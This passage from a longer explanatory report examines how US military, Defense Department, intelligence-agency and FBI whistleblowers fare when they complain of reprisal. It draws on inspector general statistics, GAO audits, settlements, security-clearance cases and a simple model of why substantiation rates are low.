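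It is hard to tell whether investigations have become faster since then, because the whistleblower sections of the Defense Department inspector general's two reports for fiscal year 2025 give the number of investigations but not how long they took. If the figures that Hegseth ordered the services to report become public, they would cover the many investigations that the inspector general leaves to others.

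The office now investigates fewer cases itself, closing 20 reprisal investigations in fiscal year 2025, down from 60 in 2018. Complaints have continued, and a fact sheet by DoW OIG (2026) records 22,341 contacts with the department's hotline and 9,609 cases referred for action, with reprisal and restriction making up 15% of the allegations. The growth of settlements probably explains part of the fall, because a settled complaint does not need a full investigation.

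### What follows a finding

When the inspector general substantiates a service member's complaint, the secretary of the military department has to act on it. For a contractor's employee, the inspector general can only recommend a remedy, which someone else has to act on. In testimony to Congress, DoD OIG stressed that managers needed to take timely corrective action after a finding of reprisal.

The two reports for fiscal year 2025 give updates on eight findings.

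| Case | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Army Cyber Command, Virginia (civilian employee) | The command paid compensation and corrected the employee's record |
| 11th Expeditionary Combat Aviation Brigade, Colorado | The subject received a general's written reprimand, filed permanently |
| 434th Aircraft Maintenance Squadron, Indiana | The subject received a letter of reprimand |
| Navy Cyberwarfare Development Group, Maryland | The Navy took no action |
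| Georgia Army National Guard (restriction) | The Army closed the case without action |
| L.C. Industries, Mississippi (contractor) | Open, awaiting the result of litigation |
| Honeywell, Minnesota (contractor) | Open, under Air Force review |
| 66th Force Support Squadron, Massachusetts | Open, under review |

The employee at Army Cyber Command did best by far. The command awarded him full back pay, about $66,000 for legal fees and $238,068 in damages. It deleted his dismissal and a 2019 performance appraisal from his record, restored 168 hours of leave and gave him an award for his service. This is close to full restoration, but it came slowly. The inspector general issued the report in January 2024, and the Army reported the remedy in February 2025, more than five years after the appraisal year began. Because he was a civilian, his case is weak evidence of what a soldier could expect.

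The updates on the Colorado and Indiana cases describe only what happened to the person who retaliated. The complainants may have had their records corrected separately. The two penalties also differ more than their names suggest, because a general's reprimand kept permanently in an officer's file can block promotion for the rest of the officer's career. None of the eight updates mentions a demotion, a dismissal or a prosecution.

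The Navy had some grounds for doing nothing. The Secretary of the Navy said that the complainant had already been made whole and that the subject had retired. If that is right, the Navy had nothing left to give back to the complainant. But other officers may notice that someone who committed reprisal could retire before being punished. Faster investigations would make it harder to avoid punishment this way.

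The Georgia case is more troubling. The inspector general found that someone in a military intelligence company had committed restriction, but the general in charge of the Army's Human Resources Command closed the case without taking any action against that person. A restriction may leave no rank or pay to restore, so discipline is often the only practical response. The Army may have had a good reason, for example that the breach was minor or careless, but the inspector general's report to Congress does not give one.

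The inspector general published the Massachusetts report in February 2025 and the Honeywell report that April. Both were still under review in August or September. The two restriction findings from Pearl Harbor and Special Operations Command Pacific were also awaiting action, and the inspector general had referred neither to the Justice Department for prosecution.

A service member may also need a correction board to repair the damage, and the board does not always agree with the inspector general that reprisal occurred. In its 2012 audit, GAO separated substantiated cases that the boards had also identified as reprisal from those they had not. A board that sees only a poor evaluation may treat the case as an ordinary personnel dispute and give the commander the benefit of the doubt. Even if the inspector general substantiated Marsh's complaint, she could still have to explain to the board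 why her record was unjust.

### Settlements

Some complainants get a remedy without any finding. In late 2017 the Defense Department's inspector general began offering alternative dispute resolution, in which a neutral lawyer from the office helps the complainant and the employer negotiate. Both sides must agree to take part, and the proceedings are confidential. Federal News Network's *New tactics by DoD inspector general mean more whistleblower cases resolved* describes the programme, which the office modelled on one at the Office of Special Counsel, which handles reprisal complaints from federal civilian staff.

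Settlement terms vary, and have included lump sums, compensatory damages, changes to working conditions and the removal of negative marks from employment records. These are broadly the remedies a complainant might receive after a successful investigation. Because settlements are confidential, outsiders cannot see how much a typical complainant gets or how often a settlement gives the person their old job back.

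The office started its settlement programme with contractors' employees. They are the closest parallel in this system to staff at AI companies because they work for private firms. In the seven years after Congress strengthened their rights to complain, investigators substantiated only four of their cases. The settlement programme soon resolved 82 cases, 36 of them in one six-month period. Employees paid from a base's own earnings brought 24 of the 82, defence intelligence staff brought two, and contractors' employees brought most of the rest. The office then began a pilot for uniformed service members.

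The office settled 29 reprisal cases in fiscal year 2021 and 55 in fiscal year 2025. The 2026 fact sheet gives 54, perhaps because it covers a slightly different period. Neither recent total shows how many complainants were service members. But if the 34 substantiated complaints come from a nearby year, more people now get something by settling than by having their complaints substantiated.

Nilgun Tolek, who directed the office's reprisal investigations, argued that settling was often better for complainants. Settling is faster, and a signed agreement commits the employer to something, while a finding of reprisal does not guarantee any action. Tolek gave the example of a complaint against Leidos, a large defence contractor. Investigators substantiated the complaint, but the department took no action because it disagreed with their conclusion.

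The drawbacks of settling fall mainly on other people. A confidential agreement can restore what a complainant lost, but nobody in authority decides whether reprisal occurred. Colleagues do not learn that the manager may have retaliated, so the next person to report a problem to that manager gets no warning. The office tries to limit this by refusing to mediate some cases, including those that raise significant questions of government policy, could set a useful precedent or involve criminal proceedings. But an employer can still pay to settle the ordinary case, in which a manager punishes one employee for one report.

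Settlement terms also depend on what each side expects if the talks fail. An employer who knows that a formal investigation could take 18 months, and will probably end without a finding, has little reason to offer much. The employee may accept a small sum for the same reason. If investigations were quicker and more likely to uphold true complaints, employees who settle without one would probably get better terms too.

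## What protection do intelligence employees get, and what do the records show?

Most federal civil servants can take a reprisal claim to an outside board, as Raiszadeh did. Intelligence employees generally can't, because the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 excludes their agencies. Since 1998, Congress and the White House have built a separate system for them, which inspectors general mostly run. Its public record is much thinner than the military's and contains very few findings of reprisal.

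### The laws

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a secure way to tell Congress about an "urgent concern". An agency or contractor employee takes the concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the concern credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions for keeping the information secure.

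DoD OIG's *Report of Investigation* (2024) defines an urgent concern as a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. Differences of opinion about public policy do not qualify, so an analyst who thinks a lawful programme is reckless cannot report it as an urgent concern. A soldier, by contrast, can raise any matter with a member of Congress as long as the communication is lawful.

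Despite its name, the 1998 act did not forbid reprisal. Reprisal for reporting an urgent concern can itself be an urgent concern, so an employee who lost a post for reporting one could report that to Congress too, but the act did not require anyone to give the post back.

President Obama addressed that gap in October 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19). It forbids reprisals through unfavourable personnel actions, such as a demotion, or through actions that affect someone's eligibility to see classified information. Employees can report much the same wrongdoing as under the military act, either to a supervisor in their direct chain of command, an inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence (who oversees the intelligence agencies) or someone those officials designate. The directive also requires each agency's inspector general to examine reprisal complaints, and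 it created the external review panels that can re-examine the results.

PPD-19 is a presidential directive, so a president can withdraw it. The Daily Beast noted that it left out people who worked for contractors, as Edward Snowden did when he leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA).

Congress put both bans into statute in July 2014. Section 3234 of title 50 of the U.S. Code covers personnel actions, and also protects lawful disclosures made directly to the congressional intelligence committees. Section 3341(j) covers security clearances and gives employees 90 days to appeal a clearance decision they believe was retaliatory. An agency that finds reprisal must return the person, as nearly as is practicable and reasonable, to the position they would otherwise have held. Section 3341 also required officials to develop policies that let people keep their government jobs during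 an appeal, where practicable. In January 2018, Congress gave contractors' employees similar protection. A later section, 3236, put the external review panels into statute.

None of these laws gives intelligence employees a right to sue over reprisal. When a CIA officer did sue, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, citing wording in PPD-19 that bars its use as the basis for a lawsuit.

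The FBI is a partial exception. A separate statute covers retaliatory personnel actions against its employees. Since December 2022, that statute has let them appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose decisions a federal appeals court can review. But Congress drafted the new right badly. GAO explained in 2024 that the statute lets employees appeal a final decision "by the Bureau", although other parts of the Justice Department make those decisions. It also starts a 180-day clock when the FBI receives an allegation, although employees send their allegations elsewhere. The Justice Department could not tell employees when they could use the right, and GAO asked Congress to fix the wording.

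### Why losing a clearance can end a career

A security clearance is an official decision that someone can be trusted with secrets. Almost every job in an intelligence agency requires one. An agency can therefore remove an employee by revoking their clearance, without having to prove misconduct or poor work, because the employee no longer meets a condition of the job.

FEDweek describes the case of Lee, whom the FBI fired because his position required a clearance he no longer had. He argued that the bureau had revoked his clearance because of his race, his national origin and things he had a right to say. In October 2024, a court held that it could not review those claims. It relied on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1988 that an outside board could not review the merits of a clearance decision.

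Lower courts have applied *Egan* widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is “Prohibited”* quotes a judge in another case, who wrote that court review of a clearance dispute was "flatly prohibited" without a clear instruction from Congress. The same reasoning defeated a retaliation claim by a contractor's former employee, according to Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*. This reasoning could also affect AI company staff whose work requires a clearance.

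An agency can also seriously harm an employee without revoking their clearance, by suspending it during an investigation. The employee can't bring a reprisal appeal during the first year of the suspension. The Washington Times (2024) reported an inspector general's finding that the FBI and other law enforcement agencies had taken away whistleblowers' clearances and pay without giving them a chance to appeal in reasonable time. Someone who goes a year without a salary may well resign, and then the agency doesn't have to dismiss them. A suspension can also affect their next job, because agencies share clearance records.

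The argument for keeping courts out of clearance decisions is that security officials are better placed than judges to predict who might endanger secrets. Officials may also need to act on a suspicion that they could not prove in court. The whistleblower lawyer David Colapinto argued the opposite in *National Security Whistleblowers* (2018). He wrote that agencies will inevitably deny wrongdoing if nobody outside can overrule them, and that GAO had concluded in 1996 that courts could handle such cases without exposing secrets. His argument is stronger for reprisal cases than for clearance decisions in general, because a judge can consider whether a manager was angry about a report without having to predict whether the employee will leak.

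### From the agency's inspector general to a panel

In an invented case, Reyes is an analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. She tells her supervisor that a contractor is billing for satellite images it never delivered. Two months later, the agency revokes her clearance because she failed to declare a trip abroad.

Reyes now has two separate procedures to deal with. She can ask a security appeals board to restore her clearance, and the board will consider whether she can be trusted with secrets. She can also file a reprisal complaint with an inspector general, who will consider whether her report led to the revocation.

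In Reyes's case, Defense Department investigators would use the same two-stage test that protects civil servants like Raiszadeh. They first ask whether a preponderance of the evidence shows that her report contributed to the revocation of her clearance. If it does, they must find reprisal unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the agency would have revoked the clearance anyway. If they think there is a 60% chance that it would have, the evidence is not clear and convincing and Reyes wins, although Sergeant Marsh lost her complaint about the leadership course on evidence of the same strength.

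If Reyes loses, she can ask the Intelligence Community Inspector General, who has authority across all 18 U.S. intelligence organisations, for an external review panel. Under Title 50, §3236 of the U.S. Code, she must finish her agency's own review first. The inspector general can refuse to convene a panel. If one does meet, it consists of the inspector general and two others chosen from departments such as Justice, Energy or State. The section sets no separate standard of proof, but the panel must decide whether a prohibited reprisal took place, so the same two-stage test should apply.

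The panel has 270 days to finish, and if it finds reprisal, it "may recommend" that the agency head remedy it, according to U.S. Code's *Inspector General external review panel*. The agency head has 90 days to respond but does not have to agree. The Daily Beast reported that PPD-19 gives the agency 240 days for its own investigation. Even if everyone met these deadlines, Reyes could wait 600 days for an answer, or longer if the inspector general was slow to decide whether to convene a panel.

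Panels can change the outcome of a complaint, as the first case to reach one shows. An NSA employee who had reported that a conference wasted public money accused George Ellard, the agency's inspector general, of punishing him for it. Defense Department investigators rejected the complaint, but the panel reversed their decision. The Daily Beast reported that the NSA's director then fired Ellard, and that other intelligence inspectors general lost enthusiasm for the new system after one of their own became the first to lose his job under it.

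The requirement to finish the agency's review first can also keep people from reaching a panel. The CIA officer who sued had complained of reprisal in April 2015. About 630 days later, the agency's inspector general still had not ruled, so the officer had nothing to appeal.

### The review that nobody finished

That officer, who sued under the CIA-assigned alias James Pars, also helped produce the best-known figures on intelligence reprisal. In September 2015 he went on loan to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's office. A year later he joined a team of six inspectors examining how six agencies had handled reprisal complaints from 2010 to 2016. The inspection began in October 2016, and the office halted it in April 2017, when the final report was nearly ready.

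The public learned of the inspection through leaks. In October 2017, POGO quoted one of the team's memos. Senator Dianne Feinstein raised it the next day at a confirmation hearing for the CIA's acting inspector general, who said he had never heard of it. The Daily Beast published the main figures in February 2018, after seeing unclassified memos from the inspection. The second-to-last row in this table is the totals minus the figures for the three agencies The Daily Beast named.

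| Agency | Allegations of reprisal | Investigated | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 62 | 13 | 21% |
| NSA | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| The other three agencies | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| All six | 190 | 61 | 32% |

The agencies' inspectors general investigated 61 complaints, ruling 57 unsubstantiated and one in favor of the person who filed it. That case, at the Defense Intelligence Agency, took 742 days. The published figures don't account for the other three, which may still have been open, since at least one complaint from 2010 was still waiting for a ruling.

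About 0.5% of all allegations were therefore substantiated, or 1.6% of those investigated. (Colapinto gave the first figure as 0.05%, a tenth of the correct figure.) The military system upholds about 2% of the complaints it closes, and the Defense Department's inspector general recently upheld 23% of its own full investigations. The intelligence agencies' rates were lower on both measures, and the gap is far wider for investigated cases.

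The rate for investigated cases is more worrying, because investigators upheld only one of the 61 even though they had presumably seen something worth pursuing in them. Many complaints deserve to fail at intake because they are late, vague or about something else. The CIA sent 21 of its 62 complaints to other offices, mainly the one that handles discrimination.

The inspectors found several reasons to distrust those decisions. Agencies had no clear standard for reprisal investigations, most of their manuals barely covered them, and some offices were unsure which standard of proof applied. Inspectors general also had an incentive to focus on other work, because they were judged mainly on how much money they saved, and a successful reprisal claim could cost the government back pay and legal fees. Rob Johnson, a former deputy head of the Intelligence Community Inspector General's office, broadly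 confirmed the findings. He said some offices had failed to interview witnesses they should have, but attributed part of the trouble to the policy being new.

Pars's role is a reason for caution, because he sued the CIA over reprisal while he was inspecting how agencies handle reprisal, and he did not tell his superiors. When they found out, the acting inspector general, Wayne Stone, removed him and stopped the inspection the next day. The official explanation was that Pars's involvement had tainted it. Some former officials thought this was a pretext for suppressing inconvenient results. The office declined to comment to The Daily Beast.

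According to an internal memo, the office's general counsel had urged the team at the outset to reach a positive conclusion, partly because it would make a good send-off for the departing Director of National Intelligence.

Removing Pars was reasonable, but his conflict of interest does little to discredit the numbers, because the team took them from agency records that someone else could have checked, and Pars did not take part in interviews at the CIA. The team's harsher language deserves more suspicion, because one source told The Daily Beast that Pars himself wrote, in the memo that Feinstein raised, that complainants had a "minimal chance" of a timely and complete decision.

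### What later reviews added

A 2020 GAO review covered the inspectors general of the Intelligence Community, the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office. In fiscal years 2017 and 2018, the six offices received 5,794 complaints of every kind and opened 960 investigations, or about one for every six complaints. By August 2019 they had closed 873 of those investigations, which took an average of 113 to 410 days, depending on the office. The other 87 had been open for an average of 589 days.

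These totals mix reprisal with matters such as fraud and misuse of government property, so they can't be used to check the figures from the halted inspection. GAO also reviewed a selection of reprisal files and found that investigators in three of the six offices had not consistently documented required notices to complainants. Without these notices, someone like Reyes might not learn the status of her case or her rights, including how to request a panel.

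GAO made 23 recommendations, and the offices have carried out many of them. For example, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's inspector general set time limits for reprisal investigations, and its case system now requires staff to record notices before closing a case. GAO still lists as open its recommendation that the Intelligence Community Inspector General set a time limit for its investigations.

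The Intelligence Community Inspector General's latest *Semiannual Report* (2026) covers October 2025 to March 2026. In that period, the office's hotline handled 1,177 new contacts, including 318 complaints and seven submissions of urgent concerns. The office completed 11 investigations and substantiated allegations in two. The investigations ranged from contract fraud to reprisal, so these figures don't show how often reprisal claims were substantiated.

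In February 2026, the Intelligence Community Inspector General moved its external review panel work to its lawyers, hoping to decide requests sooner. This could help, because panel cases depend on legal questions. But the Inspector General also said the lawyers' office had "critical staffing challenges".

The office also has trouble getting evidence. The law entitles it to direct access to information throughout the intelligence agencies, but it lacks technical access to most of their records. It often has to request files from the units it is investigating, some of them led by the subjects of the investigation. The office warned that this gives people opportunities to conceal evidence, and it reported substantial delays.

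### The missing numbers

Nobody outside the agencies can calculate how often intelligence employees currently win reprisal complaints, and probably nobody inside can either. A 2019 law required the Intelligence Community Inspector General to set up a system for learning about relevant whistleblower complaints at every agency. More than six years later, the office was still relying on manual reports from the few inspectors general who took part, so there is no reliable total of complaints or findings for the whole intelligence community.

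Other information is secret. GAO's 2020 review is the public version of a sensitive report and omits the details that the agencies wanted to withhold. The Intelligence Community Inspector General put further details of its delays and staffing in a classified version of its 2026 report. Stone's order locked away the data from the halted inspection, so outsiders can't find out what happened to the three unexplained cases or why the agencies declined to investigate most of the other 129.

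### The FBI

The FBI's record is much easier to follow because GAO examined the case files. At the Justice Department, two offices investigate retaliation complaints from FBI employees, a third decides whether retaliation occurred, and a fourth hears appeals. From 2018 to 2022, the investigating offices closed 272 complaints, and the deciding and appeals offices closed 50.

Of those 50 complaints, 24 failed because they did not meet the basic requirements, such as the employee having reported to someone on the approved list. Eight ended in settlements, and in four the Justice Department ordered the FBI to take corrective action. These two groups may overlap, so at most 12 of the 50 (24%) led to a remedy. The department had settled none of the complaints that GAO reviewed from 2009 to 2013.

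Complainants who reached the deciding office often waited a long time. The deciding and appeals offices closed fewer than half of their cases within a year, and the longest case took about six and a half years.

FBI employees who report wrongdoing are protected only if they report it to someone on an approved list. Until December 2016, that list did not include ordinary supervisors. In half of the 38 complaints from 2009 to 2013 for which GAO gave reasons, investigators closed the case at least partly because the employee had reported to someone not on the list. After Congress added supervisors, that share fell to an estimated 4%, but the Justice Department took seven years to update its regulations. One complainant said a supervisor had tried to stop a disclosure by claiming not to be an appropriate recipient.

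Very few FBI employees complain that they lost a clearance in reprisal. The bureau revoked 243 clearances from 2018 to 2022, but the Justice Department's inspector general closed only four such complaints from 2018 to 2023 and upheld none. In three, the inspector general concluded that the FBI would have acted anyway because of conduct such as stealing, searching a database without permission or giving classified information to an outsider. In the fourth, the action did not count as a clearance decision.

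Those rejections may all have been correct. The small number of complaints is harder to interpret, because many employees probably did not know they could complain. GAO found that the FBI's mandatory whistleblower training did not mention this kind of review, and that one employee challenged a revocation through the wrong procedure and had the claim dismissed. The FBI also gave at least one person 30 days to appeal when the law allowed 90.

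The department corrected the deadline in July 2024, and the training has covered clearance reprisals since November 2025, according to GAO. But GAO found that the July 2024 policy still did not require the department to remedy the harm when its inspector general found that a clearance decision was retaliatory, even though the statute required it.

### Two clearance cases

The Defense Department's inspector general upheld one clearance complaint in October 2024 and closed another in February 2025 without finding reprisal. Investigators applied the same two-stage test in both cases.

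The first concerned an officer at the Navy Cyberwarfare Development Group in Maryland. He said that in October 2020 he told a senior officer there that the group was misreporting its readiness, and that the senior officer replied, "There are some things you just don't want people to know." His handwritten notes recorded those words, followed by a sad face. The senior officer denied having this conversation, and neither of the two witnesses remembered it.

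A week later, the officer argued with a trainer from a partner organisation about what searches its database rules allowed. An inquiry cleared the officer of breaking military law. The senior officer nevertheless proposed to punish him, suspended his access to some classified material and reported him to the department's clearance office without mentioning the inquiry's conclusion. The officer refused the punishment and demanded a court-martial, which never took place. In January and February 2021 he wrote two rebuttals accusing the senior officer of abuse of authority. That August, the senior officer recommended that the clearance office revoke his eligibility.

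Investigators counted two protected disclosures, apparently the two rebuttals rather than the remark about readiness. They found the senior officer's reasons for the recommendation relatively weak and the motive to retaliate strong. They had nobody in a similar position to compare the complainant with. They upheld the complaint because the evidence that the senior officer would have made the same recommendation without the disclosures was not clear and convincing.

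The Navy's inspector general was separately investigating the officer's other allegations of reprisal under the military statute. His complaints about the same superior therefore fell under two standards of proof, and the complaint about his clearance was easier to win than those about other harm to his career.

The second complainant was a civilian who had reported matters relating to unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for UFOs. DoD OIG (2026) released a heavily redacted file on his case to The Black Vault, a website that collects government records. His agency told him in August 2022 that it intended to revoke his clearance. It also took his badges and put him on paid leave, and it revoked the clearance in December.

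Investigators accepted that he had made four protected disclosures. But the staff who proposed the revocation did not know about them, and internal messages supported their account. In one, a puzzled official asked, "[W]here is whistle blowing?!!!" The official who signed the final decision had heard that he was claiming to be a whistleblower, so investigators treated the disclosures as a contributing factor in that decision. But they also found clear and convincing evidence that she would have signed anyway, because of earlier security incidents and what they called a pattern of misconduct.

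The main difference between the cases is who wanted the clearance taken away. In the Navy case, it was the person the officer had accused. In the civilian's case, it was security staff who had never met him and whom he had not accused of anything. The investigators found no sign that someone with a grudge had prompted the staff to act, though it remains possible. Outsiders can't properly check the investigators' conclusion because much of the evidence about his conduct is redacted and the department withheld another 44 pages entirely.

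The civilian was right to fight the revocation even though he failed to prove reprisal. In January 2023, an appeals board heard his explanations and voted unanimously to restore his clearance. This doesn't contradict the finding on reprisal, because an agency can wrongly revoke a clearance without retaliating. One official estimated that the board overturned about a third of revocations.

Both men got their clearances back through the clearance system, long before the inspector general ruled on reprisal. The Navy officer waited almost two and a half years for a ruling. He had retired by then, so the inspector general could offer him no further remedy. The report recommended only that the Secretary of the Navy consider appropriate action against the senior officer, who had also retired.

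The civilian's file also shows a gap in the protection. He complained that several agencies had refused or delayed his access to specific secret programmes, which require approval beyond a clearance. Investigators held that those decisions did not affect his eligibility for classified information, so the clearance rules did not cover them. They still checked whether the delays had significantly changed his job, but decided they had not, because only about a fifth of his duties required that access. After he returned to work, a manager applied again for access, but the agency cancelled the request. In March 2023, ten weeks after he won his appeal, the agency debriefed him from his clearance, a step that normally ends a person's access to secrets.

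## Does a low rate of upheld complaints mean that reporters go unprotected?

Military inspectors general uphold about 2% of the reprisal complaints they close, and the intelligence agencies upheld an even smaller share in the only years with published counts. Rates this low could mean that investigators are failing people who suffered reprisal, but there are also innocent explanations.

The rate may be low because many complaints are weak or not covered by the law. A soldier can sincerely blame a poor evaluation on a report she made months earlier and be wrong. Employers may also settle the strong complaints before a ruling. Reprisal is hard to prove because it depends on motives, which managers seldom write down, so even a careful investigator will reject some true complaints. If commanders know that reprisal could end their careers, the rules may deter the blatant cases and leave investigators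 with mostly doubtful ones. The most troubling explanation is that investigators overlook reprisal or favor management.

Several of these are probably true at once. POGO's *Pentagon Watchdogs Rarely Side With Military Whistleblowers* sensibly points out that there is no "correct" rate to aim for, because each decision depends on the facts of the case and the state of the law.

### A thousand complaints

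Investigators could uphold 2% of complaints whether they find every case of reprisal or miss most of them. Suppose that 1,000 people complain of reprisal and investigators uphold 20 of the complaints. If only 20 of the 1,000 suffered reprisal, the investigators may have found every case. If 200 did, the investigators found at most a tenth of the cases, and at least 180 people who suffered reprisal got no remedy.

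Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and uphold a complaint when no reprisal occurred. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of unfounded complaints that they wrongly uphold. If *T* is the number of true cases and *s* is the share of true cases that they uphold, then:

upheld complaints = *s* × *T* + *f* × (1,000 − *T*)

Outsiders know only that the total is 20. The table shows some of the combinations that produce it.

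| True cases | False-positive rate | Wrongly upheld | Rightly upheld | Share of true cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 200 | 0% | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | about 10 | about 10 | 51% |
| 200 | 1% | 8 | 12 | 6% |
| 20 | 2% | almost 20 | almost none | 2% |
| 200 | 2% | 16 | 4 | 2% |

Suppose investigators uphold 20 of 1,000 complaints, or 2%, and only 20 of the 1,000 are true. If their false-positive rate is 1%, meaning that they uphold 1% of unfounded complaints, about half of the complaints they uphold are mistakes. If the rate is 2%, they do no better than choosing 20 complaints at random. The real false-positive rate is probably much lower, because inspectors general uphold a complaint only after a full investigation and several reviews. But even if it were zero, nobody could tell from the 2% whether investigators had caught all of the true cases or a tenth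 of them.

The model also leaves out victims who are too frightened to complain.

### Are the rejected complaints weak?

According to GAO's 2012 audit, inspectors general closed an average of 405 military reprisal cases a year from fiscal year 2006 to early fiscal year 2011. In an average year, they fully investigated 119 of these and upheld 25, or 6% of all closed cases.

Defense Department officials told the auditors that most of the underlying reports concerned minor personal matters, such as a supervisor who had broken the rules on performance reviews. The auditors checked this against 91 case files and found that 36% of the reports were purely personal, 33% concerned fraud, waste or abuse, and 31% were a mixture. Even the reports of fraud and waste tended to involve minor misconduct, such as using a government vehicle for private trips. But a soldier can suffer a serious reprisal for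 reporting something petty, so these figures are of little help in estimating how many of the reprisal complaints were true.

The reasons for closing cases are more informative. In 41% of the files, investigators decided that no unfavourable action had taken place. The law probably did not cover many of those complaints. In 65%, they decided that the commander would have done the same thing even if the person had not raised a concern. Many files gave more than one reason. The inspector general's office admitted in 2011 that its guidance on this second question had led investigators to close cases too early, without checking how commanders had treated other people in similar situations. An investigator who made that mistake with Sergeant Marsh, the invented mechanic, would not have learned that another soldier was late just as often and kept his place on the course.

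The number of upheld complaints also fell faster than the quality of complaints plausibly could. Inspectors general upheld 40 in fiscal year 2006 and 12 in fiscal year 2009, although they closed at least 325 cases in every full year. Full investigations fell from 156 to 69 over the same period. Complaints may have become somewhat weaker, but the simplest explanation is that inspectors general fully investigated fewer of them.

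Results also varied between offices. The Defense Department's own inspector general never upheld more than 3% of the military complaints it closed in any of those years, while the Navy's rate ranged from 2% to 16%. Smithberger (2016), testifying to Congress for POGO, said that the department's office had dismissed 86% of its military cases without a full investigation since promising reforms in 2011. That was more than double the rate at the services' own inspectors general, even though many people consider those less independent. The department's office may receive a larger share of hopeless complaints through its public hotline. Otherwise, a soldier's chances depended partly on which office took her case.

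### A second look at 156 files

The best evidence about missed cases comes from the inspector general's own office. In November 2010 Lynne Halbrooks, then its second-in-command, ordered a review of the unit that handled military reprisal complaints. Three experienced investigators re-examined a random sample of 156 cases from fiscal year 2010 and disputed the unit's decision in 82 of them (53%). POGO's *Internal Review Shows Gross Mishandling of Military Whistleblower Reprisal Investigations* gives the results by stage.

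| How far the case had gone | Cases reviewed | Decisions disputed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined at the outset | 50 | 34 | 68% |
| Closed after a preliminary inquiry | 88 | 40 | 45% |
| Fully investigated | 18 | 8 | 44% |

Some of the errors were plain mistakes about the law. The act forbids threats as well as completed reprisals. But according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, the unit told people threatened with dismissal or court martial to file again if the threat was carried out. In one case the unit decided that a punishment had nothing to do with the complainant's report, although an officer had admitted it was retaliation. It closed another case after emailing the complainant once to ask for documents, even though he had said he was deployed and had a poor internet connection.

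The reviewers thought that many of the rejected complaints would have failed anyway, so this does not mean that half of them were true. The reviewers often objected that the file held too little evidence to support any decision. GAO described the review more mildly than POGO did, saying that the reviewers did not disagree with the final outcomes but could not confirm them.

Halbrooks, who was acting inspector general by the time the review became public in 2012, denied that her staff had knowingly ignored the law. According to Government Executive's *Acting Pentagon IG answers critics of record on whistleblowers* (2012), she pointed to new staff, a reorganisation and better technology, and reminded critics that she had started the review herself. Her spokeswoman said that investigators had followed the policy in force at the time, and that the office was reconsidering some cases.

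At least one complaint from that period was reconsidered independently of the review. Mike Holmes, a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve, said the Army had investigated him because he raised concerns about a planned information operation. The unit dismissed his complaint in autumn 2010 on the ground that the Army lawyer he had spoken to was not a protected recipient. Holmes told POGO that nobody from the unit had phoned him. After his story appeared in *Rolling Stone* and his lawyer asked the office to look again, it opened a full investigation.

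The review is strong evidence that poor investigations lowered the rate of upheld complaints in 2010. It is weaker evidence that they still do, because the office has since changed its rules so that an investigator contacts each complainant early.

### The 2017 audit of civilian and contractor complaints

GAO found that some intake problems persisted after those reforms. Its 2017 audit covered cases that the Defense Department's inspector general closed in fiscal years 2013 to 2015, in which civilian employees or contractors' staff had complained of reprisal.

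| Group | Full investigations | Upheld | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | 27 | 6 | 22% |
| Staff paid from a base's own earnings | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| Contractors' and grant recipients' staff | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| Intelligence staff and clearance cases | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 103 | 12 | 12% |

The civil servants' rate looks impressive, but the office could choose which of their complaints to keep. It tended to keep those involving senior officials, sexual assault or other high-profile matters, and left most of the rest to the Office of Special Counsel, the usual route for civil servants.

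The office upheld 12 of the 1,197 complaints it closed, or 1%. But it had declined 689 of them without completing its intake process, mostly because they belonged with the Office of Special Counsel, and complainants withdrew another 42. Excluding these raises the rate to 12 out of 466, or 2.6%.

The office missed its deadlines in about 83% of its investigations, though their average length fell from 505 days in fiscal year 2013 to 406 in fiscal year 2015. Delay can lower the rate of upheld complaints because witnesses forget.

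The auditors also examined 63 complaints that the office was responsible for handling itself but had declined before finishing intake. In 16 of them, the file showed none of the reasons officials had given the auditors for skipping intake. Staff had closed 15 of these because the complaint seemed to lack an element of reprisal, such as a protected disclosure, and had recorded no reason for closing the other. Investigators said it was hard to tell whether an element was missing without interviewing the complainant. One estimated that only about half of complainants knew what they had to show.

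The inspector general replied that staff sometimes need to decline complaints that are frivolous or clearly not about reprisal, and that nearly all of these decisions had followed policy or practice or were coding errors. GAO was unconvinced, partly because the written guide that officials cited for most of the 16 dated from July 2016, almost a year after the last case closed. Officials conceded that two complaints should have gone through intake, and a third became a full investigation after the complainant supplied more information. Sixteen complaints is a meaningful number because the office upheld only 12 in three years.

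GAO also interviewed all 28 investigators and supervisors who handled these cases and asked whether they had ever observed bias by colleagues, managers or other staff involved. Eight (29%) said they had. The published figure counts interviewees who reported seeing bias, not biased people or biased decisions, and it does not separate bias towards managers from bias towards complainants.

The inspector general's office said it acts on allegations of bias, and cited an investigator who received a letter of counselling for dealing with a complainant in a way that could look biased. It also pointed to its legal independence and to the colleagues, supervisors and lawyers who review each report. These are real safeguards, but the reviews apply to finished investigations and would not catch a complaint wrongly declined at the start. The office did not generally record when investigators stepped aside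 because of a conflict of interest, so it could not tell how common such conflicts were. It accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations, including one for a clear policy on declining complaints. GAO did not reassess the office's decisions on individual cases, so its audit cannot show how many true complaints the office rejected.

### When a correction board disagrees

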